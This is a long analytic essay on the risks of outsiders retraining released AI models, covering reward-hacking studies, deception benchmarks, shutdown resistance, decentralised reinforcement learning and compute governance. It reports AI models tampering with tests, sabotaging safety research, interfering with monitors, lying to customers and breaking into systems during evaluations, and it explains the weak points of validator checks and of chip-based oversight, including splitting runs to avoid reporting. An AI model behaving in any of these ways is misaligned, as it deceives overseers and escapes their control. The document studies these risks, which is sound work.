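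Rewarding inaccurate answers produced significant misalignment in many of these fields, and the misalignment grew as training continued. The version without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary o3-mini. In the supervised experiments, by contrast, earlier safety training made no meaningful difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts. In its written reasoning, the retrained model sometimes described itself as a "bad boy" or another character unlike ChatGPT.

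Many companies might reward cheating by accident, even though few would reward bad answers on purpose. Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family that had trained on the same programming tasks. The copy trained with a weak grader, which did not detect when the model altered the tests, cheated about 80% of the time by the end of training. The copy trained with a stricter grader almost never cheated. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test. On narrower tests, the cheating model became more likely to claim results from tools it could not use and to remove safety checks that blocked its objective. The model with the stricter grader became less likely to do either.

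Anthropic reported a stronger effect in November 2025, in a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues using the company's own coding environments. They gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. According to a later OpenAI paper, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues), the model reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced this other misbehavior, probably because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being a bad actor.

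Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result on open models in 2026 were less conclusive. The first used two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. In some runs, the prompt described three cheats and told the model not to use them. In others, the models were first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that taught the cheats. All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats, but only the Olmo models did so from the documents alone.

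Broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the documents-only runs, the worst model misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average over six tests. Nearly all of this came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. Identical training without the exploitable flaws also made the same model drift slightly towards misbehaviour. The documents had already made two of the four models worse before any reinforcement learning, so cheating cannot account for all the change.

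The second attempt is closer to what an outsider might do by accident. Researchers trained Kimi K2.5 (the model behind Cursor's Composer 2) and GPT-OSS-120B in various flawed coding environments without telling the models about the flaws. Both learned to cheat, and both cheated more often in some environments they had never seen. GPT-OSS sometimes wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. After training, however, both showed almost no misbehaviour on the six tests from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes interfered with a monitor, as it had before training. Cheating did not lead to wider misbehaviour even when instructions called it "profoundly unsafe" and the models cheated anyway.

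The same two models became misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code, so they are capable of the change. The reinforcement fine-tuning result suggests that a model can learn a collection of cheats without becoming generally malicious, but it does not rule out a broader change from longer training or a larger model. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, by contrast, a large Claude model misbehaved severely after training in flawed environments. The two experiments differ in model size, realism of the environments and probably amount of training, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

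### Training for good conduct

If rewarding one kind of bad behaviour can strengthen a bad trait in general, rewarding good behaviour might strengthen a good one. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in June 2026. They wrote realistic conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They then trained one model with reinforcement learning on a mixture in which these conversations made up 5% and OpenAI's standard training data made up the rest. They trained a comparison model on the standard data alone, using the same amount of computation.

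The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers had not used in training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The gain was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three. The evaluations covered deception, reward hacking, scheming and health advice. In another run, the added conversations were only about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On a test with impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

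The gain came from the reward rather than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly. The model that improved also refused more often, 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations against 13.2% for the comparison model. These refusals explain only part of the gain, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only prompts that both models had answered.

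A model can also behave better because it recognises a test. OpenAI has acknowledged elsewhere that this has already influenced alignment evaluation results. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly addressed the problem by using data from real use of OpenAI's products in 16 of the evaluations. The model improved on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average. The benefit to ordinary users may therefore be smaller than the headline figure suggests.

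The researchers then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how much their behaviour deteriorated. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Fall in a model with no reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's values and aims | 0.46 | 0.07 |
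| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The harmful training still worsened the second model's medical advice, but the model's behaviour in other areas deteriorated much less. The comparison does not show that training on good traits caused this, because the first model had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might also make existing behaviour harder to change. If so, outsiders' training could entrench a released model's dispositions, whether good or bad.

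A training-objective limit would allow this kind of training because it scores conversations rather than the outcomes of long tasks. An outsider could also copy it cheaply. Five per cent of the computation in DeepSWE's final run would be about 460 chip-hours, or around $920 at $2 an hour, though the outsider would also have to write the conversations and criteria or pay for them. It is unknown whether so little training would work on a smaller model with a different training mixture.

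### Commercial tasks and honest graders

Most outsiders want an agent that repairs code or handles invoices, and they try to reward correct work. Cho and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about rewards of this kind. They studied Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters after reinforcement learning on maths or code, where a program could check each answer. They gave the models 1,418 prompts designed to elicit hateful, dangerous or otherwise harmful answers. The models' answers were about as harmful as before or less so, whereas models that had learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning gave more harmful answers.

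*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards of agents that browse the web and write code, even when the training data is harmless. Weaker safeguards are different from a new disposition to misbehave, since a model that answers dangerous questions too readily may still have no tendency to deceive its owner. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, all the fine-tuned models, including those trained on harmless data, deteriorated by similar amounts on general safety tests, but they differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. Cho and colleagues tested only for harmful answers, so their reassuring result provides little evidence about deception.

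*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closer to a commercial test of lying. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, casts a model as a customer-service agent whose employer would save money by denying customers something they are owed, such as a refund to the original card. The benchmark first checks, with no customer or incentive present, that the model knows what the customer is owed, so that a later false denial is a lie rather than a mistake. The 112 cases come from eight fields, including airline refunds, health insurance and debt collection, and the customer's claim is valid in 64 of them.

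The researchers also used the benchmark for training. Rewarding honesty significantly reduced lying, and none of the rewards that favoured the company's interests increased lying by more than chance variation. Rewarding successful deception did not make the model lie more often when it had an incentive to lie, but it did make its lies more successful in a control condition without that incentive. These results suggest that modest commercial pressure does not quickly make an honest model dishonest. The test could easily miss a moderate change, though, because a full run gives at most 192 scored conversations in each condition. With that many, a rise in lying from 10% to 15% would be hard to tell from chance.

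Some commercial rewards favour dishonesty more directly because they depend on persuading an audience, and misleading that audience will sometimes earn a higher reward. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The models did this despite explicit instructions to stay truthful. These changes occurred on the tasks the models were optimised for, so they don't show that the misbehaviour spreads to unrelated work.

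A company can also reward cheating unintentionally through a flawed grader, as Mako and the Tmax team both discovered. The experiments on Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS suggest that, at this scale, such flaws more often produce a model that cheats on similar tasks than one that acts against its owner. Researchers have less reason to publish experiments in which misbehavior doesn't spread beyond the training task, so the published record may make emergent misalignment look more common than it is.

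### Power-seeking and resistance to shutdown

Supporters of training-objective limits worry most about agents that gather power or resist being switched off. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect such behaviour after reinforcement learning. Many different goals would earn the same reward in the situations an agent meets during training but lead to different choices elsewhere. If the agent later faces a new choice between shutting down and continuing to run, continuing serves most of those goals better because it leaves more ways to achieve them. Under certain assumptions, the agent is therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

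The argument assumes an agent that pursues a goal, and does not specifically account for what the model was like before retraining. An outsider usually starts with a model whose developer has trained it to follow instructions, including instructions to stop. Training on a few thousand coding tasks may leave that habit unchanged if the tasks neither reward nor penalise it. It could also weaken the habit if attempts that continue after a request to stop earn more reward. The theory gives no estimate of how likely either result is.

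No published study seems to have tested the same agent for power-seeking or resistance to shutdown before and after ordinary third-party training. The companies that sell such agents may have run these tests privately. The closest public evidence comes from the reward-hacking experiments, which included a few tests for sabotage and interference with monitors but used deliberately flawed training environments. The experiments with honest graders tested for harmful answers or, in OpenAI's case, for deception and removal of oversight after training on programming tasks. None of them trained a model on the day-long work that a limit would rule out.

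A company that can pay for the training could also afford the missing comparison. It would run the original and retrained models through the same situations, some of which should resemble the agent's normal work closely enough that nothing obviously marks them as tests. Detecting a rise in misbehaviour from 1% to 3% would take roughly 760 trials of each model. Rarer behaviour is much harder to rule out. If an agent never resisted shutdown in 1,000 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 30 incidents in 10,000 real opportunities.

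## Reinforcement learning on scattered computers and the control of computing power

Nobody can yet predict how retraining will change a model's behaviour, so governments may at least want to know who is doing it. The usual proposal is compute governance, or overseeing AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. This works best when training happens in a few very large data centres. But reinforcement learning is easier than pretraining to split among small machines in different places, and some projects have run much of it on strangers' computers.

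### Why rollouts are easy to spread

When many chips pretrain one model together, each calculates an adjustment to the weights from its own share of the text, and all of them must combine their adjustments before continuing. This normally happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Over the internet, the chips would spend far more time waiting than computing. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which chips compute for 4 seconds and then spend 60 seconds combining results, so they are computing only 6.25% of the time.

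Newer methods such as DiLoCo let each site adjust its own copy of the model up to 500 times before the copies are combined, which in the same example keeps the chips busy more than 97% of the time. But the copies drift apart in the meantime. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight loses about a third of the useful computation.

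Reinforcement learning avoids much of this because most of the work is generating rollouts. A rollout depends only on the task and the current weights, so machines attempting different tasks don't need to communicate. Each one downloads the weights, attempts its tasks, and sends back the text and the scores. Kryś and colleagues say that the model may easily run 1,000 times for each adjustment the trainer computes. Generating text also takes less memory than training. A single Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

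The weights are the heavy cargo. The time to send them is

t = 8 · P · b / B

where P is the number of parameters, b is the bytes used to store each one, B is the speed of the link in bits per second, and 8 converts bytes to bits. A 32-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter is 32 gigabytes, or 256 gigabits, and takes 256 seconds over a 1-gigabit-per-second link. At two bytes per parameter, which is common in training, it takes 512 seconds. The return traffic is tiny. A 10,000-token answer is about 40 kilobytes of text, so 4,096 of them would take 1.3 seconds on the same link.

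Even during those minutes, the machines can keep making rollouts with the old weights while the new ones arrive, though these rollouts will be slightly out of date. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rollouts up to four rounds old. Its reward rose just as it did with fresh rollouts.

### INTELLECT-2 and the untrusted machines

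According to Epoch AI, INTELLECT-2 was the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run up to the end of 2025. Prime Intellect trained it from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba had released. Nearly all of the 285,000 training tasks were maths questions, and the rest were short programming problems. The model earned one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, with a small deduction for missing a requested length.

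Prime Intellect used a trusted cluster to compute the updates and send out new weights through relay servers. More than 800 machines run by volunteers generated the rollouts, and trusted validators checked the results. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run.

A volunteer who earns credit for each accepted batch has a reason to cut corners, and the validators check for the obvious ways of doing so.

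| Possible cheat | Check |
|---|---|
| Running a smaller or altered model | The worker submits a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state for each answer, and a validator recomputes the state and compares |
| Writing the answer with a small model, then passing it through the right one to get a valid fingerprint | The validator tests whether the right model would plausibly have chosen those tokens |
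| Stopping early to save effort | The answer must reach the maximum length or end where the model gave stopping a probability above 0.1 |
| Picking easy tasks | A formula based on the worker's address and the training step determines its tasks |
| Reporting absurd scores | Scores must fall within set bounds |

The fingerprints, which Prime Intellect calls TOPLOC proofs, let validators check an answer up to 100 times faster than a model can generate it. A model writes one token at a time, but a validator can process a finished answer in one pass. Validators choose submissions at random, so workers don't know which batches will be inspected. A worker whose batch fails is penalised and expelled. Producing the proofs slowed the volunteers' machines by about 1%.

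The scores are the weak point, because the volunteers' machines ran the tests on the model's code and reported the results themselves. The only check on a result that Jaghouar and colleagues list is that it falls within set bounds, so a worker that reported a pass for a failed program might go unnoticed. A trusted machine could easily repeat the marking of maths answers, but for a day-long job it would have to rebuild the whole final state of the workplace. The volunteers also held full copies of the weights, so the method suits a model that is already public better than one its developer wants to keep private.

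The run worked technically. Broadcasting the 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average. In the setting with shorter answers, a verified batch was ready about 22 minutes after the broadcast, roughly the time the trusted cluster needed for its own part of each round, so the cluster spent very little time idle. The volunteers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the cluster.

The resulting model scored slightly higher than QwQ-32B on three benchmarks, with 78.8% against 76.6% on a 2024 maths competition, 64.9% against 64.8% on the 2025 one and 67.8% against 66.1% on LiveCodeBench, but about two points lower on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the starting model, which Alibaba had already trained extensively with reinforcement learning. In later benchmarking cited by Kryś and colleagues, the model appeared worse than QwQ-32B,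 though they cannot tell whether spreading the training across scattered computers caused this. Every task required a single written answer without tools, so the run provides no direct evidence about long-horizon agents.

### Later projects

Researchers have since greatly reduced the amount of data that must be sent. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of a model's weights do not change from one training step to the next when rounded to the 16-bit format in which models usually run. That format can register a change only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. A weight of 0.01 would have to change by about 0.00004, and a typical reinforcement learning step is 13 times smaller. The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which small changes add up, and sends a weight only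 when its rounded value changes.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut each update from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the receiving machines got exactly the same weights as from a full download. If the same ratio held for INTELLECT-2, an update would be about 0.6 gigabytes, which a 60-megabit home connection could carry in under a minute and a half. The measurements cover models of up to 7 billion parameters trained on maths, so the extrapolation is uncertain. Miahi and Belilovsky also tried the method over the public internet and extended it to several trainers in different places. That setup still needs about 2.6 gigabits per second to keep the chips 90% busy, far more than most home connections provide.

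Two other systems from 2026 divide the work in a similar way. *ECHO-2* (2026) reports that a central trainer with remote rollout machines matched strong baselines on reward at lower cost, for models of 4 to 32 billion parameters over realistic long-distance links. *AuroraRL* (2026) likewise claims no loss of accuracy from using chips in different regions. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) aims to do without the trusted cluster by splitting open-weight models across consumer chips on slow links for fine-tuning. It reports over 40 times the throughput of uncompressed training with no loss of quality.

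Gensyn, a start-up that raised $43 million for decentralised AI, tried a looser arrangement. In the first version of its *RL Swarm*, each participant ran a small model of 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. The models answered, criticised each other's answers and voted on the best one. Gensyn later moved to coding tasks, with a solver model of only 0.5 billion parameters. It now lists the system as paused in its documentation and says that no official swarms are running.

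Nous Research, another well-funded start-up in the field, is better known for pretraining. Its Consilience 40B is one of the largest models pretrained over the internet. Epoch AI estimates that these models used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models of the time.

Prime Intellect, by contrast, trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster. It ran both the supervised stage and the reinforcement learning on 64 machines joined by a 400-gigabit network, nearly 700 times the average speed at which INTELLECT-2's weights had travelled. Epoch AI thinks the success will still lead to larger decentralised runs, and it may. But the company with the most experience of scattered reinforcement learning chose one site for its more ambitious model, which suggests that the disadvantages of scattering still outweigh the benefits when a team can rent the machines.

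### What compute governance relies on

The standard argument for governing AI through its hardware is that computing power is detectable, excludable, quantifiable, and dependent on a concentrated supply chain. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) lists these properties from earlier work. A huge data centre is hard to hide, a seller can refuse to supply someone, officials can count the operations in a training run, and very few companies make advanced chips. BlockTrain is meant to weaken control through hardware by letting networks of small participants train capable models.

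Three policies depend on these properties. Governments can watch the large sites, require developers to report any run above a threshold of operations, and ask cloud companies to check who their customers are and what they are doing, much as banks do. Scattering the rollouts affects some of these policies more than others.

| What regulators could use | Effect of scattering the rollouts | What survives |
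|---|---|---|
| Large, visible sites | Most of the computation moves to ordinary machines | The trainer's cluster, which may be small |
| Reporting thresholds | Each owner's share looks minor | The total, if anyone can add it up |
| Cloud companies that know their customers | A home computer has no cloud company behind it, and each of several clouds sees only its part | Whoever rents the trainer's cluster |
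| Power to stop a run | Losing some machines does not halt it | Central coordinators, where the run has them |
| Control of chip supply | None; the run needs as many chips as before, or more | Export controls |
| Oversight of the original pretraining | None | The developer and its decision to release |

Prime Intellect ran INTELLECT-2's trainer, its relay servers and the software that assigned the work, so a court order against the company would have stopped the whole project. The company's engineers avoided direct transfers between volunteers, partly to keep volunteers from seeing one another's internet addresses. They plan to remove the central coordinator, which would create what critics call the "no off-switch" problem. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no project had reached full decentralisation.

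They worry more about compute structuring, in which a developer divides one large run among several cloud companies so that no part stands out. The name comes from the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit. Detecting it would require the companies to share information, and Kryś and colleagues think that work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the sceptics' strongest version of the worry, that within a decade officials could lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means.

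Reinforcement learning on scattered computers still needs a starting model. QwQ-32B depended on a large pretraining run that Alibaba paid for, and scattered volunteers are far from being able to do the same. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model pretrained across continents, is about as capable as a conventionally trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. Compute governance can therefore still identify the few companies able to produce a model worth retraining. It becomes less effective once one of them publishes the weights, and a count of operations doesn't show whether an outsider's training rewards single answers or a day's unsupervised work.

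### Obstacles to scattering

Specialists worry less than they did about slow connections between computers. Epoch AI calculates that naive pretraining of a 671-billion-parameter model over home connections would take 5,000 years, but it expects newer techniques to make very large runs technically feasible. It also thinks good engineering can handle unreliable machines and untrustworthy participants, but it doubts that decentralised projects will gather enough chips. The largest active network it found, Covenant AI's Templar, ran at about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 1/300 of the rate of a leading data centre. Decentralised projects have been growing about 20-fold a year, yet Epoch AI does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

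That reassurance applies to pretraining, but retraining needs much less computing power. If 16 H100 chips perform 10²² operations in a week at full speed, DeepSWE's final run took at most about 3.4 × 10²² operations, which a network of Templar's speed would perform in about ten hours. This estimate favors the network, because moving work between pretraining and rollouts adds overhead, but a shortage of chips would not stop an outsider at this scale.

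Large models and long tasks are harder to spread across scattered computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and holding them at one byte each would take six of the 512-gigabyte Apple computers. The first download would take more than six hours at 1 gigabit per second, and small patches would help only with later updates. Volunteers could pool their memory by each running a few layers, but every token would then have to pass through all their machines.

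Agent training also needs sandboxes. For the programming part of INTELLECT-3 alone, Senghaas and colleagues ran more than 4,000 at once, and for software repair they kept over 20,000 prepared images of code projects. Standard tools for managing the sandboxes took 2.5 seconds per command at this scale, so the team built its own. INTELLECT-2's volunteers only had to run short programs, and Jaghouar and colleagues say that tasks with access to a file system would need stronger isolation. An outsider could keep the sandboxes in one place and use scattered chips only to generate the agent's text. The delay would be tolerable, since 200 tool calls with a tenth of a second of delay each add only 20 seconds. But someone would have to pay for a sizeable central service, and a hosting company could notice it.

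Long rollouts also go stale as the model is updated. In INTELLECT-2, each round of training took about 22 minutes, so an agent that worked for four hours would finish about 11 rounds behind, well past the four that Prime Intellect had tested. INTELLECT-3's software swaps in new weights mid-rollout and discards any rollout that spans too many versions. Scattered machines could do the same with patches that arrive within a minute or two. Alternatively, the trainer could update less often and learn more from each batch. Nobody seems to have published a scattered run on tasks as long as four hours.

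The simplest objection is that outsiders have little regulation to evade. DeepSWE's final run needed only a small rental of computing power by industry standards. Even if INTELLECT-3's 512 chips had run at full speed for the whole project, they would have performed fewer than 3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act. For a company below the threshold, the only benefit of using strangers' computers is cheaper chips, and using them slows training and requires a good deal of engineering.

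This would change if governments adopted much lower limits, such as the proposed treaty cap of 10²³ operations for retraining existing models, with monitoring from 10²². DeepSWE's run would then fall inside the monitored range, and INTELLECT-3's would exceed the cap many times over. Someone determined to go ahead with such a run might then have a reason to use scattered machines. But scattered machines would become the main gap only once a regulator was examining every customer who rents a few dozen chips for a week, including the many who are training something harmless.

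## Whether withholding agentic training hands the work to less careful developers

Finding out who retrains a released model would not make those people more careful, which gives opponents of training-objective limits an argument. Suppose a developer with a good safety team publishes a strong model but withholds agentic training, which teaches a model to act through many steps with tools. Customers still want agents, so other companies add the training, but they do less testing, less alignment training (teaching a model to act as people intend) and less monitoring of the agents in use. The resulting agents are worse than if the careful developer had trained them.

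Let a be the chance that an agent trained by the careful developer does serious harm, and b the chance for an agent trained by someone else. Let f be the share of the developer's would-be customers who get one of those other agents when the developer holds back. Restraint increases the expected harm only if

f × b > a, or f > a / b.

Withholding agentic training increases total harm if the other agents are three times as dangerous and more than a third of the customers switch to them. It cannot increase total harm if the other agents are no more dangerous, even if every customer switches.

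There are three main ways to dispute the argument that withholding agentic training hands the work to less careful developers. Outsiders may ignore a model released without that training and start from open models that already work as agents, such as Kimi, GLM and Qwen. Withholding the training may instead remove the strongest starting point and slow everyone's progress. Or the supposedly careful developer may be no more careful than the companies that replace it.

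### Where outside trainers start

Companies that sell retrained agents have mostly started from models that were already agents. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after measuring how well candidate models knew programming, kept track of state and predicted Cursor's own code, and considering how efficiently they would run. None of these criteria concerned safety. *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative* (Tunguz 2026), an investor's analysis, says that Chinese open models are about five times fresher than American ones and that their makers update them three times as often. Open models can also be cheaper. According to the newsletter post *Thinky's Twinky Inkling*, a June paper by Thinking Machines and the investment firm Bridgewater showed that a fine-tuned open model could outperform the best closed ones at a tenth of the price.

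These models can already do long tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* describes one job in which up to 300 copies of the model work together over 4,000 steps. Import AI relays Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 designed and checked a small chip in a single 48-hour run without help. These are the developer's own accounts of its best cases, but the tasks are as long as those a training-objective limit is meant to rule out.

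People do not choose models on strength alone. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Kimi K2 Thinking was downloaded less than 5% as often in its first month as OpenAI's gpt-oss models were in theirs, although Kimi scored higher on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified (56.2% against 42.6%). Most people who download a model never retrain it, so these counts are only a rough guide to what trainers prefer. Some businesses also avoid Chinese models altogether. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that financial firms hesitate to use them, partly because inherited censorship could distort their analysis. Such firms might welcome a model without agentic training from a careful American developer and pay someone to turn it into an agent.

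A model released without agentic training could also attract outsiders if it predicted text much better than the open agents do. Cursor gave copies of a smaller Qwen model three amounts of extra pretraining on code, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better earned higher rewards afterwards. A developer that published the best text predictor in the world would therefore give outsiders something that Kimi doesn't, even if the model had never used a tool. The argument that withholding agentic training hands the work to less careful developers is strongest in this case.

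### Inkling's borrowed start

An outsider can also use open agents to prepare a model that has had no agentic training. Thinking Machines Lab did something similar with Inkling, an open model of 975 billion parameters that it pretrained itself on 45 trillion tokens. The lab says it began the later training with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data generated by other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. This step took a small fraction of the later training's computation, most of which went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million rollouts.

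If a company able to pretrain a model of this size found it useful to borrow data, a smaller company would have even more reason to. Borrowed examples could get a model without agentic training past the stage where it fails every attempt. One developer's decision to withhold that training therefore does little to slow outsiders while they can still get examples from Moonshot's models.

A model trained on another model's outputs does not necessarily inherit its faults. Albergotti describes an experiment in which CTGT, an AI company, trained a smaller model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. The smaller model did not pick up DeepSeek's censorship. The experiment covered only one pair of models and did not test general safety. Albergotti also points out that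 if censorship is this easy to remove, so are other guardrails.

That last point weakens the displacement argument, which assumes that the agents people use would keep the benefits of the developer's careful training. They would if the developer kept the weights and ran the agent itself. If it released the weights, outsiders could retrain that agent too, and the comparison would be between two sets of agents trained by outsiders. The careful developer's version would still start with better habits, and some might last, as they did in OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits.

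### How far open models trail

Customers are more likely to switch to another developer if its models are nearly as good. Epoch AI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the most capable closed ones by a few months, according to the blog post *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*. Open and closed developers have both released stronger models since then, so the lag may have changed.

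In July, Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other models. The table gives scores on two coding benchmarks and on FORTRESS, which mixes dangerous requests about weapons and violence with harmless ones that look similar. Higher scores are better throughout, so a low score on the harmless requests means a model refuses too many of them.

| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | FORTRESS, dangerous requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests |
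|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 54.3% | 63.8% | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 50.7% | 51.3% | 54.1% | 98.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 58.6% | 71.3% | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 62.1% | 82.7% | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 55.4% | 64.0% | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 54.2% | 73.8% | 65.2% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 64.6% | 89.5% | 82.4% | 98.1% |
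| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 80.0% | 84.6% | 96.0% | 55.1% |

On SWE-bench Pro, GLM 5.2 was 2.5 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol but almost 18 behind Claude Fable 5, so the size of the lag depends on which model is used for comparison. Some of the coding scores come from the models' own developers, who may have used different set-ups. Retraining can narrow the gap. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor's Composer 2.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, although it was built on the rather weak Kimi K2.5.

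The lag in hacking ability is less certain. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, had to estimate Kimi K3's overall ability from one benchmark of 41 exploit-writing tasks. They used many more tasks for the other models and gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error.

One developer's pledge to withhold agentic training is less effective when other open developers are close behind. The developer's customers can switch to a reasonable substitute, and outsiders lose the advantage of its model only until another open developer catches up. If its model leads the next best open one by three months, the pledge slows outsiders by about three months at most.

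### Safety tests before and after retraining

The argument about displacement also assumes that outside trainers are less careful. The clearest published comparison of a model before and after a third party's training comes from Cognition, which built SWE-1.7 from Kimi K2.7 and says it trained SWE-1.7 specifically to be trustworthy. Cognition found that Kimi K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns. It reports that in one surveillance test, Kimi K2.7 complied in all eight attempts and SWE-1.7 refused in all eight, citing civil rights and privacy. Eight refusals are weak evidence, because a model that complied 30% of the time would still refuse all eight attempts in about one of every 17 such tests.

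Cognition also tests whether a model repeats propaganda and whether it writes less secure code depending on whom it is working for. It concludes that careful later training can greatly reduce these risks in open models. The tests respond to customers' worries about Chinese models and don't cover the danger that motivates limits on outcome reward. An agent could pass all of them and still break out of its sandbox to finish a job.

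Cognition seems to have become more open about safety. AI Agent Index's *Devin*, a 2024 entry in a public database of agents, lists the company's safety policies as "Unknown". Cursor monitors its models during training and adds rewards against unwanted behaviour, but the examples in its technical report are product defects, such as Composer 2 starting to write long passages of reasoning into code comments, or to use only the terminal and ignore its other tools.

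Thinking Machines, which built Inkling from scratch, did much more. In Inkling's model card, the public description of a model and its tests, the company reports testing it for deception, sabotage and the ability to act as an agent. It also tested versions whose tendency to refuse had been suppressed, to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The company concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open models, and it tells anyone building on Inkling to run their own tests before deployment. Even so, Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the card much shorter than he expects from American AI companies.

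Those results are for Inkling as released. Thinking Machines says it is still studying how fine-tuning on Tinker affects safety. As a demonstration, the company had Inkling write, run and evaluate a job that fine-tuned Inkling itself to avoid the letter "e". The job took about 27 minutes, and the scoring function checked only for that letter. An outsider in a hurry could likewise test only for the new skill.

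Published scores can also be out of date. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) audited 12 versions of open chat models and found that developers often quote the same trust score for successive versions without recording when they measured it. A third party that copied the starting model's score into its own model card would repeat the mistake, even though it had changed the model much more.

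On FORTRESS, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, did worse on the dangerous requests than the open models Inkling and GLM 5.2. Claude Fable 5, also closed, did best on them but rejected many harmless ones. The scores therefore don't consistently favor closed developers over open ones. Thinking Machines chose the comparison, and a model that refuses dangerous questions may not behave well as an agent. Still, the scores suggest that replacing one developer's agent with another's could make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on the two developers.

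### Whether the leading developers are careful

Incidents in 2026 give critics good reason to doubt that the supposedly careful developers are careful. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Anthropic's models gained access to real systems during theirs. An opening letter in The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* mocks the idea that closed companies' "safe" models protect everyone from dangerous open ones. Kilo, which makes coding tools, raises a different problem in *Two AI Stories, One Enterprise Trust Question*. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its safety classifiers to see what its models could do, and outsiders have to trust the company's judgement about how to design, contain and report such tests.

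These incidents show that a, the risk from the careful developer's agents, is higher than its supporters might have assumed, but not that b is any lower. The two companies were running more capable models, often in tests designed to provoke hacking, and they investigated and published what went wrong. Outside trainers have published far less about their failures, and nobody knows whether they have had fewer or have not looked for them.

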